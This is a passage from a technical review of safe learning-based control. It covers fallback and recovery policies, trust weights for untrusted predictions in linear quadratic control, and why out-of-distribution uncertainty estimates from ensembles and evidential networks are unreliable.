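*Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then handing control to the fallback permanently. It comes from an ensemble of models of the robot's dynamics, with a penalty added where the models' predictions differ. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted cost is 3, ignoring the discount factor γᵗ. With a penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the learned policy may act. In a less familiar state, the penalty might be 4, which would raise the total to 11 and trigger the fallback.

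This rule avoids late handover because it checks each action before the policy takes it. The fallback is assumed to be able to complete the whole task within the budget from the start, and it should still be able to do so after any permitted action. When a later action fails the check, the fallback takes over from a state that the previous check already covered. Whether an action is permitted depends on the uncertainty about what will happen under the fallback, regardless of how familiar the action is.

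Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the range the models allow, which is hard to ensure in unfamiliar conditions. A limit on expected cost still allows occasional collisions. In five training runs on a real remote-controlled car, which had to drive around three tyres to a goal, the method stayed within the cost limit throughout and roughly doubled the original policy's reward.

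### A fallback trained for emergencies

Another way to make handovers succeed is to train the fallback on the states in which it will take over. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this for robot arms that learn by trial and error. People steered the arm by remote control from near-failure states back to safe ones, giving 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for a real USB-insertion task. A recovery policy learned from these demonstrations before the main training began. GRAM's joint training, which alternates between robust and adaptive behaviour, has a similar effect.

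A safety critic checks each action of the main policy. It estimates the risk of a future violation, such as excessive force, and its own epistemic uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The table shows the unsafe events during training and the final success rate on the USB task.

| Method | Unsafe events, USB | Final success, USB | Unsafe events, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
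| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% | 776 |
| Recovery on high risk | 32 | 66% | 626 |
| Recovery on high risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% | 479 |

The uncertainty signal made a large difference here, but only in combination with the risk estimate. Shithil and Liu report that the combined rule had 31.1% fewer unsafe events than a rule based on uncertainty alone. That implies about 695 unsafe events for uncertainty alone, only a tenth fewer than with no recovery policy. A controller that falls back only when it is uncertain will miss dangerous situations in which its uncertainty is low.

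Early in training, the arm sometimes switched repeatedly between the two policies, because the recovery policy moved it away from danger and the main policy then moved it straight back. Hysteresis alone would not fix this, because the switching comes from that conflict and not from noise in the signal. The switching became rarer as the main policy improved. The method does not guarantee safety, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. On the USB task, 15 unsafe events remained.

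### Asking an expert

A person can handle situations for which nobody has trained a fallback. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) proposed relying on a person in such situations for self-driving cars. They trained several networks on demonstrations to estimate how likely an expert would be to follow a given route. The car scored each route by the lowest likelihood that any network gave it, and chose the route with the highest score. A route that only one network rated as likely would therefore lose to one that all of them rated as fairly likely.

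This pessimistic planning helped on roads unlike those in training, but not enough. In a driving simulator, it raised the success rate on roundabouts from 20% with a single network to 42%. Filos and colleagues therefore added a rule for asking for help. If the networks' log-likelihoods for the chosen route vary by more than a threshold, an expert takes over, and the networks learn from the expert's driving. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, but the method needed many of them, and learning from new ones could make the car forget earlier skills.

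The expert in these experiments was the simulator's autopilot, which can take over instantly at any moment, but a human driver needs a warning. Filos and colleagues examined 50 crash scenes for each method and found that disagreement among the networks was a useful sign of danger four seconds before a crash, while the likelihood from a single network was not. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in four seconds. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and take the wheel has about 14 metres left to act.

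## Can the weight be learned from results instead of from unfamiliar inputs?

A controller can set the weight α from how accurate its past predictions were, without estimating its own uncertainty or measuring how unfamiliar its inputs are. For example, a demand forecast that has been wrong all week gets little weight today, even if its inputs looked normal. The controller can learn this way only from errors that it can observe and recover from.

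### Performance with good and bad predictions

The theory behind these designs measures performance by the competitive ratio, which is the cost of the decisions made divided by the lowest possible cost with perfect knowledge of the future, in the worst case. Consistency is this ratio when the predictions are exactly right, and robustness is the ratio when they may be arbitrarily wrong. Lower is better for both. Robustness here means a limit on cost, not the policy's robust behaviour.

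In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the trade-off with a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and who has a forecast of how many days the season will last. Their trust parameter runs in the opposite direction to α. In terms of α, the skier buys on day 100(1 − α) if the forecast is at least 100 days, and otherwise waits until day 100/(1 − α) to buy.

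| α | Purchase day, long forecast | Purchase day, short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With α = 0.5 and a forecast of a long season, the skier pays 49 in rent and then 100 for the skis. If the season ends that day, renting throughout would have cost only 50, so the skier has paid almost three times the minimum.

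The skier buys at most once and must choose α before learning whether the forecast was right. A controller that acts thousands of times can revise α as results come in.

### Mixing in a forecast of disturbances

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) applies these ideas to a linear system with a quadratic cost:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

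The controller is given *A* and *B*, and a learned model forecasts the disturbances *w*, such as gusts of wind. At α = 0, the controller treats all future disturbances as zero and takes the action −*Kx*, where *K* is a fixed matrix. This is a linear quadratic regulator. At α = 1, it treats the forecast as correct. The mixture is called λ-confident control because the paper writes α as λ.

For example, let *x* be a single number with *A* = *B* = 1, and let each step cost *x*² + 2*u*². The mixed action is then

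$$u_t = -\tfrac12 x_t - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\hat s_t, \qquad \hat s_t = \hat w_t + \tfrac12 \hat w_{t+1} + \tfrac14 \hat w_{t+2} + \dots$$

Both controllers correct half of the current error. The forecast-based one also offsets part of the coming disturbances, giving less weight to later ones. Averaging two stable controllers can make the system unstable, but that cannot happen here if the forecasts do not depend on the state, because both controllers respond to the state in the same way.

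The extra cost compared with perfect knowledge has a simple form in this example:

$$\text{extra cost} = \sum_t \left(\alpha \hat s_t - s_t\right)^2,$$

where *s* is the same sum as *ŝ* but with the actual disturbances. Suppose the system starts at its target and a single disturbance of 1 arrives. With perfect knowledge the total cost is 1, so the costs in the table are also ratios to the minimum.

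| Forecast | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| −1 | 2 | 3.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 17 | 82 |

A fixed α above zero gives no protection against arbitrarily bad forecasts, because the cost grows with the square of the forecast. The paper's bound on the competitive ratio reflects this. In simplified notation, part of it is

$$\text{competitive ratio} \le 1 + c_1\alpha^2\varepsilon + c_2(1-\alpha)^2,$$

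where ε is the total squared forecast error, weighted by its effect on the system. The term with ε is the price of trusting wrong forecasts, and the last term is the price of ignoring right ones. With *c*₁ and *c*₂ set to one, the best weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The weight is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0.5 for ε = 1 and 0.2 for ε = 4. Its formula has the same form as the one for cautious control, with forecast error in place of relative variance. At this weight, the two terms add up to ε/(1 + ε), which stays below 1 however bad the forecasts are. But a controller would have to know ε in advance to use this weight.

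### Fitting the weight to past forecasts

The paper's self-tuning rule avoids this problem by learning α during operation. After each step, the controller can calculate the disturbance that actually occurred, because *w*ₜ = *x*ₜ₊₁ − *Ax*ₜ − *Bu*ₜ. It then chooses the weight that would have minimised the extra cost so far. If each disturbance counts only once, with no effect on later steps, this weight is

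$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_t \hat w_t w_t}{\sum_t \hat w_t^2},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. This is the slope of the least-squares line through the origin when actual disturbances are plotted against predicted ones. If the forecasts are always 2 and the outcomes always 1, α is 0.5, which corrects the exaggeration completely. If the outcomes are always −1, the slope is −0.5, so the controller sets α to 0 and ignores the forecasts.

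A forecast can be inaccurate and still very useful. In *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025) object that earlier guarantees depend only on the size of the prediction errors, not on how the predictions vary with the disturbances. They measure the value of predictions by how much the cost falls when a controller uses them optimally.

More accurate predictions can also accompany worse control. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) reports this for networks that learned to control a simulated population of neurons. The gain, or strength of the control input's effect, varied between simulations, and some networks did not receive its value. Such a network could predict the recorded training data more accurately on average while still mispredicting the effect of its own actions. A weight based on average prediction error would have given it more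 influence. The self-tuning rule helps by scoring forecasts on their effect on control cost, but it assumes that *B*, the effect of actions, is known.

Self-tuning is slow to react after a long good run because old results count as much as new ones. Suppose the forecasts are perfect for 100 steps and then have the wrong sign, with every disturbance the same size. After *m* bad steps, the simplified rule gives

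$$\alpha = \frac{100-m}{100+m}.$$

The weight falls slowly, to 0.82 after 10 bad steps, 0.33 after 50 and zero after 100. The paper's bound for self-tuning levels off as the forecast error grows, but it has an extra term for how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions* extends the approach to disturbances that combine several hidden sources, again with a worst-case limit on the competitive ratio.

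### A weight that only falls

Many learned policies output actions without forecasting anything. Li and colleagues extended the method to such policies in their 2022 paper, the one with the theorem on unstable averages. They also allowed an unknown nonlinear part *f* in the system:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + f_t(x_t,u_t).$$

The fallback is the regulator −*Kx*, designed from the known linear part. To compare the learned policy with results, the method infers the forecast that would explain the policy's action. In the scalar example, an action *û* implies a forecast of *ŝ* = −2*û* − *x*. If the state is 1 and the policy outputs −1.5, it acts as if the coming disturbances summed to 2. If they actually sum to 1, the slope is again 0.5. This inference is approximate because a neural network need not follow the formula and the nonlinear part depends on the states the system visits.

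The weight α starts at 1. At each step, the controller calculates the slope and sets α to either the slope or the previous α minus a fixed amount, whichever is smaller. With a fixed amount of 0.01, the fallback takes over completely within about 100 steps, even if the learned policy is perfect, unless the state reaches its target first.

The stability guarantee requires the fallback to be able to control the real system, including the unknown part. Suppose that *f* changes by at most *L* times the change in its inputs, and is zero at the target. In the scalar example, the regulator halves the error at each step and the unknown part adds at most 1.5*L* times the error, so

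$$|x_{t+1}| \le (0.5 + 1.5L)\,|x_t|.$$

The error shrinks if *L* is below 1/3. The general condition is

$$L < \frac{1-\rho}{C\,(1+\lVert K\rVert)},$$

where *C* and ρ describe how quickly the fallback reduces errors in the linear model, as in the calculation of minimum dwell time. Under this condition, Li and colleagues prove that the state eventually approaches its target even if the learned policy is poor.

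The state may move a long way from the target before the fallback takes over. If the error grows by half at each step for ten steps, it reaches 58 times its original size. With *L* = 0.2, the fallback reduces the error by at least a fifth per step, so it could need 19 steps to return the error to its original size, and a walking robot would have fallen long before then.

The limit on cost is also weaker than in the linear case. The proof bounds the competitive ratio, which is the controller's cost divided by the optimal cost, only if the learned policy's actions are close enough to optimal. With a worse policy, it guarantees only stability.

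Li and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a fallback designed for twice the true masses. Two of the four learned policies became unstable when the pole started at a large angle, but the combined controller kept the pole stable. For this test, they limited how quickly α could fall so that the fallback would not take over too soon.

Their second test used a real change in demand for electric-vehicle charging. They trained a policy on data from a garage between May and August 2019, and simulated five charging stations that share a limited power supply. The COVID-19 pandemic then reduced the number of cars, and afterwards arrivals remained more spread out over the day than before. The table gives the average total reward in each test period.

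| Test period | Learned policy | Combined controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 | +27% |

The combined controller earned slightly less reward than the learned policy alone in familiar conditions, and much more after the change. But the published rewards do not include the fallback on its own. Since α can only fall, the fallback may have made most of the decisions in 2021, and using it alone might have worked just as well. The result is therefore good evidence that the learned policy needed help, but weak evidence that learning the weight was the best way to help it. The stability theorem also does not strictly cover this test, because it requires *f* to be zero at the target, and new cars can arrive even when no car is waiting for charge.

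### Learning from delayed errors

A weight that can only fall is a poor choice when the problem is temporary, such as a forecasting service that fails for an hour. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, allows the weight to recover. The method mixes forecasts instead of actions. If φ̂ is the learned forecast and φ₀ is a safe default, often zero, the controller plans with

$$\phi = \alpha\hat\phi + (1-\alpha)\phi_0.$$

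It uses model predictive control, which finds the best sequence of actions for the next *k* steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Unlike self-tuning, the planner can handle nonlinear systems and limits on states and actions.

Mixing forecasts avoids averaging a left turn with a right turn, because a single planner chooses the whole route. But the mixed forecast can still match neither source. If one forecast puts a cyclist on the left of the road and the other on the right, the mixture puts the cyclist in the middle. Li proves that the controller can always find a permitted action and that the real system stays within its limits. However, the proof assumes that an action permitted under one forecast in the allowed range is permitted under all of them, which is false in the cyclist example.

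The quality of a *k*-step forecast becomes fully known only after *k* steps, so each update uses a forecast from *k* steps earlier:

$$\alpha_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\alpha_{t-k} - \beta g_{t-k}\right).$$

Here *g* is the rate at which the squared forecast error rises with α, and β sets the size of the update. The experiments used *k* = 5 and β = 0.05. For the simple error (α*ŵ* − *w*)², with forecasts of 2, outcomes of 1 and a starting weight of 1, *g* starts at 4 and the weight changes as follows.

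| Steps | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The weight approaches the self-tuning value of 0.5 but does nothing for the first five steps. However, it follows recent errors instead of averaging over the whole history, so Li's bound holds without the extra term for variation over time.

The bound depends on how well the best fixed mixture would have done. If the learned forecast has a total squared error of *a*, the default has *b*, and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, that mixture has an error of

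$$\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

With *b* = 4, this is 0 for a perfect learned forecast, 0.8 for *a* = 1 and 3.85 for *a* = 100. A very inaccurate forecast therefore does little harm once the controller has learned to ignore it. If both forecasts always miss by the same amount in the same direction, no weight can reduce the error.

The price of learning also enters the bound, as a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{Tk+k^2}$$

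for a run of *T* steps. With *k* = 5, this term is 0.16 per step over 200 steps and 0.016 over 20,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest for long runs, and says little about the first few seconds after conditions change.

In the linear quadratic case, Li also gives a lower bound that matches the upper one up to constant factors, provided that the system can be pushed in every direction and disturbances are frequent enough. The lower bound is stated for any policy, but the proof starts from the cost of a controller with a fixed α, so it shows that the method is close to the best mixture of the two forecasts rather than the best possible controller. For nonlinear systems, nobody has yet given a matching lower bound.

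Li tested the method on a simulated robot that follows a looping path for 200 steps. In the middle third of the run, an attacker added large errors to the forecasts at two of every five steps. The controller that fully trusted the forecasts became unstable. The learned weight α dropped almost to zero during the attack, and the controller using it had the lowest total cost of the four tested, which included self-tuning and a regulator that ignored the forecasts. The method also limited the rise in cost on a simulated nonlinear robot arm under the same kind of attack. In both tests, the controller received the true disturbances after the delay, without noise.

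### Where results can replace an uncertainty signal

Learning the weight from results solves two problems with signals that measure unfamiliarity. First, in the earlier robot-arm example, the full jug would lower the weight, but the unfamiliar tablecloth alone would not. Second, the designer does not have to decide how much disagreement among networks counts as high.

The method works best with forecasts because the controller can check them even when it ignores them. At α = 0, it can still compare the forecast with the next disturbance, so the weight can rise again. A policy's actions are harder to judge because if the fallback steers right, the controller does not observe what would have happened if the learned policy had steered left. It needs a model of the system to estimate that, and the model may be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions. Li therefore leaves learning from another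 policy's suggested actions to future work.

In GRAM, the robot never learns its true friction or load, so it cannot directly measure the error of its latent feature. It could instead use the error of a one-step movement prediction, but wrong estimates of load and motor strength might cancel out in that prediction. A good one-step prediction also does not guarantee that the chosen gait is safe over the next fifty steps.

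The mathematical guarantees also rely on conditions that many robots do not meet. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for controllers that learn during operation generally compare those controllers with linear policies and assume that one feedback rule can stabilise the entire state. No such rule exists for a legged robot, because it cannot recover from every position.

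Delay is a more basic limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that an error revealed late can help analyse a decision afterwards but cannot directly control it. They suggest relying on earlier indicators, constraints or fallbacks that can be reversed. As with smoothing an uncertainty signal, the harm from delay depends on how quickly the system can fail. For a charging controller that acts every five minutes, waiting five steps for feedback takes 25 minutes, and some cars charge later than they should. For a walking robot, the same wait takes a tenth of a second, but a foot may already have slipped by then.

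An engineer could combine the two by letting an uncertainty signal lower α immediately and good results raise it again. A false alarm would then cause only a short period of caution, and a failure on familiar-looking inputs would still lower α after the first errors. The experiments with λ-confident methods described here do not include an uncertainty signal, so they do not show how well this combination would work.

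## Why do uncertainty estimates fail where they are most needed?

A policy is unreliable in conditions unlike its training (out-of-distribution conditions) because training never corrected its outputs there. Its uncertainty signal usually comes from a network that learned from the same data, so training never corrected the signal there either. The signal often rises in unfamiliar conditions, but only because of how the network happens to extrapolate.

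### Ranking, calibration and relevance

An uncertainty signal ranks well if it is higher in riskier situations. It is calibrated if its values match how often errors occur, so that actions given a 30% chance of error are wrong about 30% of the time. It is relevant if the errors it tracks affect the task. Most tests measure only ranking. AUROC, for example, stays the same if every score is divided by ten.

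The weight α depends on the values of the uncertainty signal as well as their order. If one of the two actions is right and the loss is the squared distance from it, the best α is the probability that the adaptive action is right. Suppose the signal is an estimate of the probability that the adaptive action is wrong, and the controller sets α to 1 minus the signal. The table compares a calibrated signal with one that is ten times too low, for two actions a distance of 1 apart.

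| True chance that the adaptive action is wrong | α, calibrated | Loss | α, signal too low | Loss | Loss with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Both signals rank the four situations perfectly. The low signal does almost no harm in the safest situation, but in the riskiest one its loss is about eight times that of the calibrated signal.

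GRAM avoids this error because its thresholds are percentiles of the signal itself, so dividing every value by ten would leave α unchanged. But the percentiles don't measure risk. In familiar conditions α drops below 1 on 10% of steps, whether the adaptive gait would fail on none of those steps or on half of them.

An uncertainty estimate can also be calibrated but irrelevant to how the robot should act. A network may correctly output high uncertainty about whether the motors are 2% weak, even though the robot should walk the same way in either case.

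### Confidence far from the data

Many networks are piecewise linear, so far from the training data their outputs continue along straight lines. Consider a classifier that gives one of two classes the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}},$$

after training on inputs *x* between −1 and 1. At *x* = 1 its confidence is 88%. At *x* = 10, ten times further out than any training input, it is practically 100%. A network that predicts its own variance can fail in the same way. If the predicted variance is falling towards the edge of the data, it may keep falling beyond it.

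Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how often image classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 models, when the threshold for confidence-based scores was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A similar test of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset and more than 92% from a second. The first dataset has the same task as the training data, so many of the model's confident answers on it may have been correct.

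A classifier can also be unsure about familiar images. Some training images show several objects, so more than one label is right. The resulting uncertainty is aleatoric (from ambiguity in the input), not epistemic (from a lack of data). Confidence scores separated these images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

One remedy is to train the network to give high uncertainty on a set of unfamiliar examples. This improved the detection of new kinds of object on most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects. A policy trained to give high uncertainty for everything unfamiliar might likewise lose some of its ability to adapt beyond its training range.

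Adding an explicit "anything else" class has a different weakness, which is that the classifier can fail to reject inputs unlike the examples it was given for that class. One classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. The gate in PROOF, which learned from labelled image faults, had a milder version of this problem. It missed more of the faults that were absent from its training than of those it had trained on.

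### New inputs with familiar features

Distance measures often compare a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. This can hide novelty, because a network learns the features its task requires and may discard the rest. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training task did not require telling cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

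A linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images gives an estimate of the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, since a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from the largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error (1 minus the AUROC) was more than 5% on a difficult test set. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this is not a strict limit.

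Real detectors did worse still, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect in order to choose features.

A more accurate model of the training data does not solve this problem. In an example from the same paper, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring each input by its true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to inputs further to the right, where the unfamiliar ones happen to be. If the unfamiliar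 inputs had a mean of −2 instead, this model's AUROC would be 0.08.

A walking robot's student network might produce nearly the same internal features for a locked joint as for a very weak motor, because it trained only on weak motors. GRAM has some protection against this because its epinet receives the raw history as well as the base network's features. Keller and colleagues' distance measure relies on the features of an existing policy, and they acknowledge that nothing in the policy's training forces those features to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Enforcing that separation would have required retraining the policy, which their method is meant to avoid.

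### Ensemble members that share an error

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides epistemic uncertainty into three parts: the gap between reality and the best model the network could represent, the randomness of training, and chance variation in the data collected. An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights captures only the randomness of training.

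Suppose three networks have learned to estimate a robot's load from examples of up to 3 kg. With 9 kg on the robot, they might estimate 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 kg, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 kg when the error is 6 kg. More networks would measure the disagreement more precisely without bringing it closer to the error. Training each network on a different part of the data would not help much either, because no part contains a load above 3 kg.

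Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, derived what disagreement measures in a simplified case. They studied models in which only the last layer learns and which have more features than training examples. In the basic case, every model fits the training data exactly. They proved that the variance among such models is the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model:

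$$\text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\left[(h - h_\infty)^2\right].$$

The disagreement therefore estimates how much the prediction would change if the network were larger. It generally can't be interpreted as uncertainty from limited data. Earlier experiments with full neural networks are consistent with this. The combined predictions of four networks closely matched those of one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

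The proof covers random-feature models with little or no regularisation, whereas real networks learn their features. It also assumes that the models differ only in their random features, but the fixed random networks in GRAM's epinet add another source of disagreement, which training removes mainly near the training data.

Disagreement between networks can also shrink as the networks grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) suggests that a large network behaves like a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, because it averages over many internal parts. Such averages vary less than single predictions. If the predictions of single networks have a variance of 0.16, averages over groups of 16 independent networks have a variance of 0.01. Kirsch sorted 24 image classifiers into groups and compared the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, they disagreed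 less, and detection of unfamiliar images slowly got worse.

Ensembles of ten networks that read handwritten digits fit this idea. When Kirsch made the networks wider, their accuracy stayed about the same, but their disagreement collapsed on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images still rose slightly, which means that disagreement ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones a little more reliably. The ranking does not always improve, because other researchers found that detection became markedly worse with width on a harder image dataset.

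This matters most for designs with fixed thresholds. In CHEQ, for example, a disagreement of 0.15 among the critics gives α = 0.2. If larger critics disagreed half as much in the same situation, α would be 0.7. An engineer would therefore have to reset the thresholds after changing the size of the critics.

Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten sub-networks from a single wide one. On standard image models, larger extracted ensembles were generally better at identifying the images the model got right, but the calibration error was worse throughout. Kirsch cautions that the results do not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) instead changes the ensemble's training loss. It reports that this restores two properties epistemic uncertainty should have, without making the ensemble less accurate or less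 well calibrated.

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, uncertainty about a model's weights can vanish even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Using a Laplace approximation, they showed that as the training set grew, detection performance fell towards that of a model with no uncertainty about its weights.

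Their experiment treated only a linear last layer as uncertain, and enough varied data can fully determine such a layer. A more flexible network can remain undetermined for inputs the data don't cover. In the earlier two-number example of GRAM's epinet, *x*₂ was zero in every training history, so more data of the same kind would not have determined the weight on *x*₂. The objection is therefore strongest for simple models and for ensembles whose members all extrapolate in the same way.

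### Evidence set by a training parameter

The evidence that an evidential network reports, its number of virtual observations, should grow as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for many common training losses it does not. In classification, training pushes the evidence for class *k* towards

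$$e_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda},$$

where *p*ₖ is the true probability of the class for that input and λ is the strength of a penalty on confident outputs. The engineer chooses λ, and the size of the training set does not appear. With two classes, the total evidence is 2 + 1/λ, which is 102 for λ = 0.01 and 12 for λ = 0.1. A common measure of uncertainty divides the number of classes by this total, giving 0.02 and 0.17. In experiments, the epistemic uncertainty of such networks stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though their accuracy improved.

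Removing the penalty makes the problem worse. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proved that, without it, one common type of loss is lowest when the network is completely certain, however few examples it has seen. In their simulation, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the penalty, λ determines the network's total uncertainty over the training examples, which they call an "uncertainty budget".

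They also compared evidential networks' uncertainty estimates with a direct measurement. They drew 100 new training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how much the predictions varied. The evidential estimates differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no data. Their analysis also covers regression, the usual form of prediction in control.

Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept these results but argue that the method is still useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, treats evidential uncertainty as a heuristic. It rewards the network for spreading its confidence over several explanations and stops training before the network becomes completely certain. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new training objective and changes the output layer,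 which together keep the evidence from growing excessively.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reply in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* with a Bayesian interpretation, in which the method measures uncertainty about an input's class probabilities while treating the network's weights as known. They agree that this uncertainty does not disappear with unlimited data. Their interpretation clarifies what the uncertainty estimate means, but the estimate still does not measure how much data is missing.

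The critics do not deny that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection requires only ranking inputs by uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found that smaller values of λ always improved detection in their tests, although a smaller λ also makes the network output more evidence from the same data. An engineer who needs a weight between robust and adaptive behaviour would therefore have to convert the ranking into values some other way.

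Shen and colleagues propose training many networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty fell as data increased, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. However, it takes much more computation, and it relies on the original networks disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs. If they share an error, the evidential network will learn to reproduce it with low uncertainty.

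The critique applies to GRAM only by analogy. Queeney and colleagues took the form of GRAM's weighted average from evidential learning, with α as the share of evidence behind the estimate. But its uncertainty signal comes from an epinet with a different loss, so the critique's proofs do not cover it. The similarity is that the parameters δ and β determine how much evidence a given disagreement represents.

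### Noise mistaken for missing knowledge

Because predicted variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty, a policy that relies on it is often overconfident when conditions change, as Bui and colleagues note.

Suppose a robot learned from people who passed pillars on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The robot predicts high variance at every pillar, although it has seen hundreds of them. At its first glass door, which looks like an open doorway, it may predict low variance. A weight based on this variance would make the robot more cautious at the familiar pillar than at the glass door.

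Wang and colleagues describe PROOF's predicted variance as a proxy for "epistemic unreliability", but training fits it to errors on familiar terrain and on deliberately corrupted images. The variance also rises during an ordinary jump.

### Difficulties specific to control

Most of the evidence above comes from classifiers that judge separate images. In control, errors add up over time, so their effect depends on whether they cancel. Suppose a robot's speed is wrong by 1 cm/s on each of 1,000 steps over 20 seconds. If the error is equally likely to be forwards or backwards, independently at each step, the robot typically ends up about 0.6 cm from its intended position. If the error always has the same sign, it ends up 20 cm away. An uncertainty estimate that correctly gives the size of the error at each step is the same in both cases.

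Correlation also makes tests look more informative than they are. If the correlation between successive values of the signal is 0.95 and fades steadily over longer gaps, 1,000 steps give an estimate of its average no more precise than about 26 independent values would. A test with a million steps may contain far fewer different situations than steps.

Changed dynamics can also produce a familiar history. A foot slips only when its sideways force exceeds the available grip, which is the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. If a slow walk needs a sideways force of 0.08 times the downward force, it looks the same on dry concrete with a coefficient of 0.8 and on ice with 0.1. Neither the epinet nor a prediction error can detect a difference that has not yet affected the movement. If the robot then turns on the ice and needs 0.3 times the downward force, it slips. More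 training data or a better ensemble would not help, because the recorded history does not show which surface the robot is on.

In other cases the uncertainty signal rises even though the change does little harm. When Keller and colleagues altered the inputs of a robot arm's policy, their best distance measure detected some changes almost perfectly. The effect of these changes ranged from a drop in success rate of less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. The measure detected some changes to the scene only moderately well, although they reduced the success rate by about 40 points. A weight based on this measure would therefore make the robot more cautious about some mild changes than about some serious ones.

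As noted earlier, a measure can seem to predict failure when it is mainly recognising tasks with few demonstrations. Predicting which attempts at a single task would fail was harder in the same tests. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.61, and disagreement between two policies had 0.55. Part of the reason is that 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score based on the first observation can predict. With deliberately altered inputs, the AUROCs rose to 0.79 and 0.75, respectively. These signals can predict failures with a visible cause much better than failures that depend on chance during the movement.

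### Too few samples

Even a good uncertainty model gives a noisy signal if the controller draws only a few samples from it. For *N* independent samples from a normal distribution, the relative standard deviation of the estimated variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-1}}.$$

With GRAM's eight samples, the variance estimate for each of the eight numbers in the latent feature has a relative error of 0.53. The estimate is less than half the true variance about 16% of the time and more than twice the true variance about 5% of the time. Reducing the relative error to 0.1 would take about 200 samples.

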